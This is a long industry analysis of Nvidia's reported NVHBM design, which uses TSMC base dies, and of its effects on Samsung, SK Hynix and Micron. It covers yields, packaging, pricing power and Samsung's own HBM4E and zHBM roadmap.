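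Even if the report is right, Samsung would have to qualify its NVHBM separately, because the base die, controller and link would all be new. But Samsung could reuse the core dies and the assembly method, which were the likely sources of its trouble with HBM3E. The report would also mean that Nvidia accepts a Samsung base die in standard HBM of the same generation as NVHBM, so the TSMC requirement would not reflect a general objection to Samsung's base dies.

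SK Hynix began sending 12-layer HBM4E samples to major customers in June, on schedule, according to Chen (2026) in *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers*. Samsung had sent its first samples only a few weeks earlier.

Samsung's management is cautious about its lead. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung faces tougher HBM4E test after HBM4 comeback* that the company's semiconductor chief told executives in August not to treat the success of HBM4 as a complete recovery. The next generation, HBM4E, will be harder to mass-produce.

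### What the shared design would equalise

Under the arrangement Nvidia reportedly wants, all three makers' stacks would have the same memory controller, the same link to the processor and the same transistors in their base dies. Samsung would lose the advantage of having a newer base-die process than SK Hynix and Micron.

Samsung can now offer HBM4 that runs faster than its competitors' and ask customers to pay for the extra speed. In NVHBM, DRAM that could run faster than Nvidia's controller and link allow would not make the accelerator faster. It would still help the DRAM maker, because more of the finished stacks would reach the required speed.

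The makers would also share the risk of a design error. SK Hynix had a signal problem in 2026 that delayed it and gave Samsung an opening. If Nvidia's PHY had a similar fault, or TSMC delivered base dies late, all three makers would have to wait. A maker could no longer win orders by having a working base die months before the others.

Sharing an interface hasn't made HBM suppliers equal. All three companies' HBM3E followed the same JEDEC specification, yet SK Hynix's HBM revenue was more than four times Samsung's in the second quarter of 2025. With Nvidia's design, the three would also share the base die's circuits, but each would still handle its own DRAM and assembly. Those two areas probably contributed more than the base die to Samsung's failure to get HBM3E through Nvidia's tests.

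### What would still separate the three

By the earlier estimates, the base die would account for only about 3 to 7 per cent of a stack's price, so most of the stack's value would lie in the parts that differ between suppliers.

The yield of the core dies and the success of stacking determine how many stacks a maker gets from its DRAM wafers:

good stacks per wafer = dies per wafer × DRAM yield × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack

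Suppose two makers buy identical base dies, get 640 DRAM dies from each wafer and build 12-layer stacks. The first has a DRAM yield of 70 per cent and makes 99 per cent of its bonds successfully, so 0.99¹², or 89 per cent, of its stacks work and it gets about 33 good stacks from each wafer. The second has a DRAM yield of 60 per cent and a bond success rate of 98 per cent, so only 78 per cent of its stacks work and it gets about 25. The first maker therefore has almost a third more stacks to sell from the same number of wafers.

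The 1c yields are secret. Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race* that Samsung's HBM4E had reached a reliability yield above 70 per cent in internal tests by July. Reliability yield is normally the share of parts that survive stress testing, so it doesn't show how many dies on a 1c wafer work. A year earlier, before HBM4, Patel and colleagues judged that Samsung's HBM yields were worse than SK Hynix's and Micron's.

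The companies also assemble their stacks differently. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and join each layer by pressing and heating it. SK Hynix melts the solder of the whole stack in one step and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, a method called MR-MUF. Patel and colleagues consider it more productive, since it replaces a dozen pressing steps. SK Hynix's compound also conducts heat better than the film, and the method lets the company add bumps that carry heat away.

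That advantage could matter more in NVHBM. If Nvidia's controller and link make the base die hotter, every maker's DRAM will get the same extra heat from below, and the stack that cools best will stay furthest below the temperature limit. If the link is efficient enough to make the base die cooler, as in the better case Yogananda and Li simulated, SK Hynix's method will matter less.

The suppliers also differ in how they wire power through the stack. Micron went from having no standard HBM3 product to competing in HBM3E, which Patel and colleagues attribute to its work on vias and power delivery. Micron claimed 30 per cent lower power consumption than its rivals, but Patel and colleagues said nobody had yet verified this. Any part of that saving that comes from Micron's core dies would remain even if Samsung used a TSMC base die.

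Delivery can also depend on equipment. Until late 2024, SK Hynix bought all its HBM bonding machines from one company, Hanmi. After SK Hynix ordered from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories in April 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that production of SK Hynix's most important products could have stopped within months, or even weeks, if it had not placed a new order with Hanmi. A shared base die would not protect a memory maker from a dispute like this.

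A shared base die also wouldn't change how much DRAM each company can make. Samsung is the largest DRAM maker and plans to spend 76.8 trillion won on its semiconductor division in 2026, according to 东方财富网's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026), though this includes its foundry. It told investors that HBM4E and HBM5 have larger dies and need more metal wiring steps than earlier generations, which limits how many a factory can produce. A company with spare clean-room space would therefore have an advantage that Nvidia's design can't remove.

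### What each maker gains and loses

Samsung would give up the most because it is the only one of the three that can make an advanced base die itself. Schilling (2026) reported in *Hot Chips 2026* that Samsung presented the base die as a major advance at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. Samsung can still use this selling point with customers that let it make their base dies, but not for NVHBM.

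Samsung still has a head start on the 1c DRAM that Nvidia also requested, because it already ships 1c DRAM in HBM4. Makers learn from volume production which defects appear after stacking, and they can't fully learn this from ordinary memory modules. Samsung's lead will shrink as SK Hynix and Micron move to 1c, so its value depends on how soon Nvidia needs large numbers of NVHBM stacks.

Two days after the NVHBM announcement, Shaik (2026) argued in *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips* that Samsung could beat SK Hynix and Micron to supply NVHBM for Rubin Ultra. The roadmap reported in March listed standard HBM4E for that processor, so the opportunity may come later than Shaik expected. Under the TSMC requirement, Samsung would keep any advantage from its 1c DRAM but lose any advantage from its own base die.

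The request mostly fits SK Hynix's existing plans, since the company reportedly meant to use the same combination of base die and DRAM in its HBM4E. SK Hynix would benefit because Samsung's 4nm base die would no longer compete in this part of the market. But Samsung would gain access to the same TSMC process, so SK Hynix's early alliance with TSMC would no longer set it apart.

The 1c condition is the harder part for SK Hynix. The company announced the first 1c DRAM chip in August 2024, but that was ordinary DDR5. An HBM core die must also have vias, be ground thin and work in a hot stack. After the delay to its HBM4, SK Hynix would have to change the base die, the controller and the DRAM generation in one product.

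陳 sees a further danger for SK Hynix in packaging. TSMC already packages processors with HBM and is developing ways to stack chips directly on one another. If it makes both the processor and the base die, it could eventually take over some of the stacking that SK Hynix now does. This is speculation about a later stage, because SK Hynix still stacks, bonds and tests the DRAM in the NVHBM arrangement 陳 describes.

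Hsiao noted that SK Hynix was also reportedly considering Intel as a second source in September. Intel could provide extra capacity if TSMC's 3nm lines were full, and even an unused offer from Intel might help SK Hynix negotiate with TSMC. But Nvidia's request would rule Intel out for NVHBM unless Nvidia made an exception and paid for a version of the controller and PHY on Intel's process. Intel is therefore more useful for SK Hynix's other HBM products, and there is no report that SK Hynix has placed an order.

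Micron probably has the most to gain. It had already chosen TSMC for its HBM4E base dies, both standard and custom, so the request does not take away a product it planned to sell. Moving from its own memory process to 3nm would also be a bigger technical step for Micron than for either competitor, and Nvidia would supply the hardest parts of the design.

Micron, the smallest of the three suppliers, would benefit most if Nvidia could easily move orders between them. It had 18 per cent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, so gaining 5 percentage points would increase its HBM sales by 28 per cent, whereas losing 5 points would reduce SK Hynix's by a tenth. To win those orders, Micron would need enough DRAM capacity and a good yield on 1-gamma, its name for 1c, which it began sampling in ordinary memory in February 2025.

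### Protection at Nvidia or loss of bargaining power

Samsung's acceptance of the NVHBM terms looks sensible given what happened with HBM3E. When Samsung couldn't qualify at Nvidia, it lost more than half its market share and took about two years to recover most of the loss. Refusing the terms might have excluded it from another generation while SK Hynix and Micron took part.

Samsung also has other business with Nvidia to protect. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) reported that Samsung's chip chief, Jun Young-hyun, met Jensen Huang in Seoul on 8 June. They discussed HBM4E samples, plans for memory up to HBM5 and the possible manufacture of a future Groq chip at Samsung Foundry. None of the reports says that Nvidia linked these deals to NVHBM, but Samsung had good reason to avoid a dispute with a customer of both its memory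 and foundry businesses.

In the short term, however, refusing would have cost Samsung less than the full price of the lost stacks, because it could have sold the same DRAM elsewhere, perhaps for more. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that HBM was selling at close to the price of conventional DRAM. HBM stores less data in the same area of silicon, so at equal prices per bit, a wafer of conventional DRAM brings in more revenue.

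A rough comparison uses the densities given earlier for an SK Hynix DDR4 chip and the company's HBM3. The HBM prices are TrendForce's averages for 2026 and 2027. The price for all DRAM is an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, which 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) attributes to Counterpoint.

| Memory | Gigabits per mm² | Price per gigabit | Revenue per mm² of DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
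| Ordinary DRAM, Q3 2026 | 0.296 | $1.90 | $0.56 |
| HBM, 2026 | 0.16 | $1.67 | $0.27 |
| HBM, 2027 forecast | 0.16 | $3.70 | $0.59 |

Current chips are denser than these, but the comparison depends only on the ratio between the two densities. It leaves out yields and the extra cost of stacking, which would make HBM look worse. On these figures, HBM earned about half as much per unit of silicon as ordinary DRAM in 2026. Its price is forecast to more than double in 2027, but that would only make the two roughly equal.

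The makers could therefore reduce their HBM output without losing revenue, which gives them a strong position in negotiations with Nvidia. SK Hynix has already moved capacity to ordinary DRAM during its HBM4 delay. HBM is also a smaller part of their business than its publicity suggests. It provided about 12 per cent of Samsung's DRAM sales and 14 per cent of SK Hynix's in the third quarter, based on Bernstein's estimates and TrendForce's DRAM revenue figures.

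This is a serious objection to the view that NVHBM will turn the memory makers into interchangeable contractors. Nvidia can make two suppliers' stacks technically interchangeable, but it can replace one with the other only if the other has unsold capacity. If Samsung provides 41 per cent of supply in 2027, as UBS expects, customers could do without it only if the remaining 59 per cent covered all demand. The industry's total capacity would therefore have to exceed demand by 69 per cent (1 ÷ 0.59 = 1.69). To do without a supplier with a 20 per cent share, about what UBS's forecast leaves for Micron, capacity would have to exceed demand by 25 per cent.

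Prices would come under pressure well before that point. With even a small surplus, each maker would have some stacks left to sell, and Nvidia could buy from whichever charged least. Switching suppliers is slow now because each maker uses a different base die and validation takes a long time. A common base die would make switching faster, so the makers would probably lose pricing power sooner in the next downturn than they would with their own designs.

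Long-term contracts may soften that effect. Samsung has signed multi-year memory agreements with ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more and wants such contracts to cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity in 2030. These contracts also limit what Samsung can earn in a shortage. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings in long-term agreements apply to about half of all DRAM purchases.

The timing is better for Nvidia than the present shortage makes it look. Most of the large new memory factories are not due to start production until 2028, according to Counterpoint, and Samsung expects supply to remain tight that year. Nvidia also plans to launch Feynman, its first processor likely to use NVHBM, in 2028. If NVHBM reaches large volumes only then, the three memory makers will have their strongest bargaining position before most of the orders arrive, and Nvidia will find it easier to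 switch between their stacks at about the time new factories begin to ease the shortage.

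## The HBM that Samsung plans to keep making itself

Until NVHBM ships in large volumes, nearly all of Samsung's HBM will use base dies from its own foundry. The Seoul Economic Daily reported that Samsung will keep using these dies in standard HBM and in the custom HBM it sells to other customers. Nvidia will also keep buying standard HBM, so which foundry makes the base die depends more on the product than on the buyer. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to a report relayed in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026).

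The plan is less firm for custom HBM because, as 권 noted in September, another customer's design could still require a TSMC base die.

### Two routes for one stack

A standard HBM4E stack passes through three parts of Samsung:

1. The memory division makes the 1c DRAM wafers, forms the vias, tests the dies and grinds the wafers thin.
2. The foundry division makes and tests the base dies on its 4nm process.
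3. The Test & System Package organisation bonds the core dies to the base die and seals the stack.
4. Samsung tests the finished stack and ships it to the company that will package it with a processor.

The stack leaves Samsung only at the last step. Until then, Samsung has to find any fault and bear the cost. On the NVHBM route, designs and wafers pass between companies much earlier.

| Stage | Standard HBM4E | NVHBM, as reported |
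|---|---|---|
| Memory controller | In the processor, designed by the customer | In the base die, designed by Nvidia |
| Base-die test circuits and connections to the core dies | Samsung | Not disclosed |
| Base-die wafers | Samsung Foundry, 4nm | TSMC, 3nm |
| Core dies | Samsung, 1c | Samsung, 1c |
| Stacking and testing | Samsung | Samsung |
| Packaging with the processor | The customer's packaging company | Probably TSMC for Nvidia's own processors |

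The companies first exchange design information. Whoever completes the base-die layout needs to know where Samsung's vias will land, which Samsung treats as a trade secret. Samsung's engineers need to know enough about TSMC's die to bond and test it, and TSMC will want to keep that information from Samsung's foundry. TSMC then sends wafers or dies to Samsung, and Samsung sends finished stacks to the packaging company.

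NVIDIA says its memory partners will validate and offer NVHBM. This suggests that Samsung will sell the complete stack and do at least some of the validation, but it doesn't settle who buys the base dies from TSMC.

The companies also haven't disclosed who is responsible for defects. If a finished NVHBM stack returns wrong data at full speed, the cause could be a weak DRAM cell, a poor bond, a manufacturing fault in the base die or an error in Nvidia's circuit. Samsung can investigate the first two using its own records, but it would need data from TSMC and Nvidia for the others. It would also need a way to test the DRAM without going through Nvidia's controller.

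A base die defect that appears only after stacking costs much more than the die itself. If one die in 100 had such a defect, the lost sales would average about $9 to $16 for every stack built, based on the earlier price estimates. Foundries usually limit their liability to replacing faulty wafers, so Samsung would have good reason to negotiate over the DRAM lost when a base die is faulty.

A shorter stack would put less DRAM at risk. In August Shaik reported that Nvidia wanted an eight-layer version of NVHBM to improve yields and ease the memory shortage, even though each stack would hold less data.

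### Standard HBM4E

HBM4E is the main new product Samsung plans to make in-house. The company shipped the first 12-layer samples on 29 May and plans two other sizes (Samsung, 2026). Mass production will begin in the first half of 2027, with a larger increase in the second half.

| Layers of DRAM | Capacity | Time to read the whole stack at 3.6 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 GB | About 9 milliseconds |
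| 12 | 48 GB | About 13 milliseconds |
| 16 | 64 GB | About 18 milliseconds |

Each core die holds 4 gigabytes in all three versions. The last column is based on the assumption that all three also run at the same speed, since bandwidth depends on the interface, not the number of layers. An eight-layer stack would then offer the same bandwidth as a 12-layer one with a third less DRAM, which would make it attractive when DRAM is scarce and a customer needs bandwidth more than capacity.

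Samsung claims that HBM4E is 16 per cent more energy-efficient than its HBM4 and has over 14 per cent better thermal resistance, a measure of how much the stack heats up for each watt it uses. HBM4E also transfers data about 20 per cent faster, at 14 gigabits per second per pin compared with 11.7 for HBM4. The higher speed nearly offsets the efficiency gain, so a stack at full speed should use about as much power as its predecessor, but run somewhat cooler because of its better thermal resistance.

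The base die contributes to this. Song (2026) reports in *SamsungElectronics Applies 2-Nanometer Process to HBM5* that Samsung's 4nm process offers transistors with two spacings and several switching voltages. The HBM4E base die uses compact transistors in some places and very fast ones in others. Samsung also rearranged the metal wiring to save power and improved the paths that carry heat away.

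### Customers for in-house HBM

Samsung has named few customers for HBM4E or custom HBM. Most of the information comes from press reports, which describe agreements at very different stages.

| Customer | Reported product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | HBM and other memory, foundry work and packaging | Memorandum of understanding, July 2026 |
| AMD | HBM base dies | Reported, unconfirmed by Samsung |
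| Amazon | HBM4 and HBM4E for Trainium4 | Reportedly in talks |
| Meta | Custom memory for its AI chips | Reported |
| Nvidia | Eight-layer HBM4 | Shipments reportedly planned for the second quarter of 2027 |

Broadcom, which designs AI chips for other companies, has the largest public agreement with Samsung. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, HBM·파운드리 협력 강조…AI ASIC 시장 겨냥*, reports that Samsung and Broadcom agreed to cooperate on more than $200 billion of memory and foundry business over five years, until 2030. That averages more than $40 billion a year, which exceeds Samsung's entire annual HBM revenue at the rate Bernstein estimated for the third quarter of 2026. But the agreement is a memorandum of understanding, not a firm order, and the total includes more than HBM. Broadcom helps Google design its TPU accelerators, so some of this memory may end up in Google's chips.

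AMD already bought most of its 12-layer HBM3E from Samsung. *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*, from Tom's Hardware, says Samsung hopes this relationship will lead to foundry orders for AMD's logic chips. According to a Korean report in November, cited by Wang (2026) in *Samsung to reportedly make AMD, Nvidia HBM base dies*, Samsung plans to make base dies at a second plant in Taylor, Texas, with AMD taking most of the output and Nvidia some of the rest.

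The Taylor plan is far off. Five days before that report, Samsung had told investors only that it was considering further factories, and its first Taylor plant was still receiving equipment. Base dies made in Taylor for Nvidia also needn't conflict with the TSMC requirement, since Nvidia could use them in standard HBM.

Amazon's Annapurna unit is Nvidia's only named NVHBM partner. *Even Amazon is in line to buy Samsung's HBM4 chips* (Shaik, 2026) reported on 4 December that Amazon was negotiating with Samsung and SK Hynix to buy HBM4 and HBM4E for Trainium4. This makes it less likely that the first Trainium4 chips will use NVHBM, but doesn't rule it out, because NVHBM is a version of HBM4E and a news report might not distinguish the two.

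Meta could become a customer of the custom business that Samsung wants to keep. In November, Farooqui (2026) relayed a claim that Samsung is making custom memory for Meta's AI chips. But that memory may not be HBM with a custom base die, so this is only weak evidence that Samsung has found a customer for one.

### The roadmap from Hot Chips

At the Hot Chips conference on 23 August 2026, three days before Nvidia announced NVHBM, Samsung showed what it wants to offer such customers. Its researcher Sangwook Han presented a plan to add functions to the base die in three phases. *삼성·SK, '핫칩스 2026'서 차세대 HBM 병목 다른 해법 제시* (이, 2026) gives the fullest account.

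The first phase resembles NVHBM. Samsung would replace the wide PHY with a smaller die-to-die link and move the memory controller into the base die. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung calls the purpose "XPU area reclamation", meaning that the processor designer regains space for computing. Samsung therefore has its own design for a base die like the one TSMC would make for Nvidia, and it could offer that design to Nvidia's competitors.

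Samsung also adds a small block of SRAM to the base die for repairs, which can store data in place of failed DRAM cells. Ordinary spare cells serve only the core die they are on, but the SRAM block can cover faults in several dies. This could save a stack in which one die has more faults than its own spares can replace.

To deal with the extra heat, Samsung proposes a heat path block, which it says lowers peak temperature by more than 35 per cent. The percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. If it applies to degrees Celsius, a 35 per cent cut would lower 100°C to 65°C, but it may refer to the rise above the surrounding temperature, which would mean a smaller drop.

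In the second phase, the base die would monitor and test itself. It would contain sensors for temperature, voltage and ageing, along with circuits that test the memory without external equipment. Samsung also proposes an "advanced HBM" with two further additions:

- A direct connection from the base die to external memory would give the processor more capacity without using more of its own edge.
- Small processing units would prepare data inside the stack, so that less of it had to travel to the processor.

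The third phase, zHBM, would remove the interposer and stack the DRAM directly on the processor. Samsung would join the layers with hybrid copper bonding, which presses copper pads together without solder bumps. The pads can be smaller and closer together than bumps, and the signals travel a much shorter distance, which saves power.

Heat is the main obstacle, because the DRAM would sit on top of the hottest chip in the package. Samsung says hybrid bonding cuts thermal resistance by 20 per cent and the base die's temperature by 11 per cent compared with existing methods (Im and Jeong, 2026). Those gains are modest for such a large change in where the memory sits. According to Wang's (2026) *Samsung eyes zHBM products from 2029 as heat remains key hurdle*, the first products are due in 2029 or later. Samsung was still defining the specifications in late August.

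This last phase would also make the choice of foundry more important. One method Samsung proposes is to bond whole wafers together before cutting them into chips. If TSMC made the processor, one company would have to send its wafers to the other, or both would have to use a third company. Having Samsung make the processor too would avoid this, so zHBM would give Samsung's foundry a stronger selling point than a base die alone can.

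### What Samsung gains by making everything

Samsung's main argument for making base dies in-house is that its divisions can work together from the start of a design. If the DRAM team needs more power in one part of the stack, for example, the foundry team can change the base die before either design is final. Samsung says this saves time and money, and offers its HBM4 base die as proof. According to Song, the die met its performance and yield targets from the first sample, about three months after Samsung began preparing the process.

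Three months is fast, but Samsung's engineers were adapting a 4nm process they knew well. The version they used is Samsung's fourth and has been in mass production since before HBM4. The three months also exclude the time spent designing the die, and there is no equivalent figure for a TSMC base die.

The day after Nvidia announced NVHBM, Cho Sang-yeon, who runs Samsung's American chip business, contrasted Samsung with companies that outsource their base dies. Cho said Samsung manages the integration itself, according to 권 (2026), in *조상연 삼성전자 美 총괄 "메모리 중심 컴퓨팅이 해법"…zHBM 2029년 뜬다*. If the Seoul Economic Daily's October report is right, Samsung will outsource the base die for NVHBM.

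The market record gives this argument only limited support. Samsung shipped HBM4 ahead of SK Hynix, but nobody has shown that outsourcing the base die caused SK Hynix's delay. Samsung's HBM3E, made entirely in-house, took more than a year to pass Nvidia's tests.

Chen (2026) argues in *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon* that TSMC and Intel can't copy Samsung's combination. But Chen also describes the foundry's new customers as overflow from a market that has run out of capacity. If so, many of them chose Samsung because it had capacity, and integration with memory was at most a secondary reason.

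### The cost of running two routes

Using base dies from both TSMC and its own foundry means more engineering work for Samsung. It needs separate test programmes for the two kinds of stack and has to learn how each base die behaves under heat and pressure during bonding. It must also keep TSMC's confidential information from its own foundry engineers, which prevents some of the cooperation that Samsung presents as its advantage.

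Samsung also couldn't sell a finished NVHBM stack to AMD if Nvidia cut an order, because AMD's processor would have no matching link. Core dies might be easier to redirect. If Samsung used the same 1c die and via pattern in both products, it could wait until stacking to decide which to build. Whether Nvidia's design allows this is unknown.

The price of TSMC's wafers is a smaller concern. TSMC plans to raise its prices by up to 10 per cent from 2027, according to a Korean article summarised in Radio Seoul's *Big Tech Turns to Samsung as TSMC Raises Prices, 2nm Yield Improves*. A 10 per cent rise would add $4 to $6 to a base die costing $40 to $60, which is less than 1 per cent of the stack's estimated price.

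Using TSMC also eases the load on Samsung's own 4nm lines. Choi (2026) reported in *Samsung Foundry, Home to NVIDIA's 'Grok 3' Chip* that those lines were effectively running at full capacity by August and that Samsung was raising prices on new orders for some processes. Samsung had also planned to more than triple its HBM production in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway*. Each NVHBM base die that TSMC makes leaves room on Samsung's lines for a standard base die or another customer's chip.

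### The possible 2nm base die for NVHBM

According to a single unnamed source, Samsung was assessing whether to bring production of some NVHBM base dies back in-house if TSMC ran short. The 2nm detail comes from 黃. Assessing the idea doesn't commit Samsung to it, and there is no report that Samsung has started a design, reserved wafers or obtained Nvidia's agreement.

A second base die would make sense only if Nvidia expected a shortage at TSMC that was large, lasted for years and affected base dies more than processors. Nvidia could cover a moderate shortfall by giving up some other 3nm product, because by the earlier estimate a million stacks need only a few thousand 3nm wafers.

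Samsung also couldn't make the die without Nvidia's help. Nvidia owns the controller and the link, so it would have to give Samsung Foundry the logic description. Engineers would then have to redo the physical design for Samsung's process. Nvidia would also have to qualify the new stacks and accept the variation between base dies that it reportedly wanted to avoid.

There is no published schedule for this work, but comparable projects give a rough idea of how long it would take:

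- Physical design of the controller and PHY might take 6 to 12 months, which is an assumption.
- Manufacturing and validation with memory could take 10 to 12 months, as GUC planned for its HBM4 PHY.
- The move from customer samples to mass production could take another 7 to 13 months, based on Samsung's HBM4E schedule.

These steps would take 23 to 37 months if done one after another. Some overlap, so the total could be shorter, but work begun in January 2027 still might not produce large volumes before late 2028. If NVHBM reaches high volume with Feynman in 2028, the two companies would need to start the second design well before they knew how much TSMC could supply.

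Samsung's plans for HBM5 would make the work easier. Song reports that HBM5 will need to run more than 50 per cent faster than HBM4E, and that Samsung will use 2nm base dies with more closely packed vias to reach that speed. Samsung would learn how to build vias and high-speed memory circuits on the 2nm process by developing these dies. But it would still need a new version of Nvidia's private link.

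Capacity could be a problem at Samsung too. Its foundry expects demand for its 2nm process to exceed supply in 2027, so it would have to withhold wafers from paying customers to reserve them for a base die that Nvidia might never order. Samsung is unlikely to do that unless Nvidia pays for the reservation or guarantees a minimum order.
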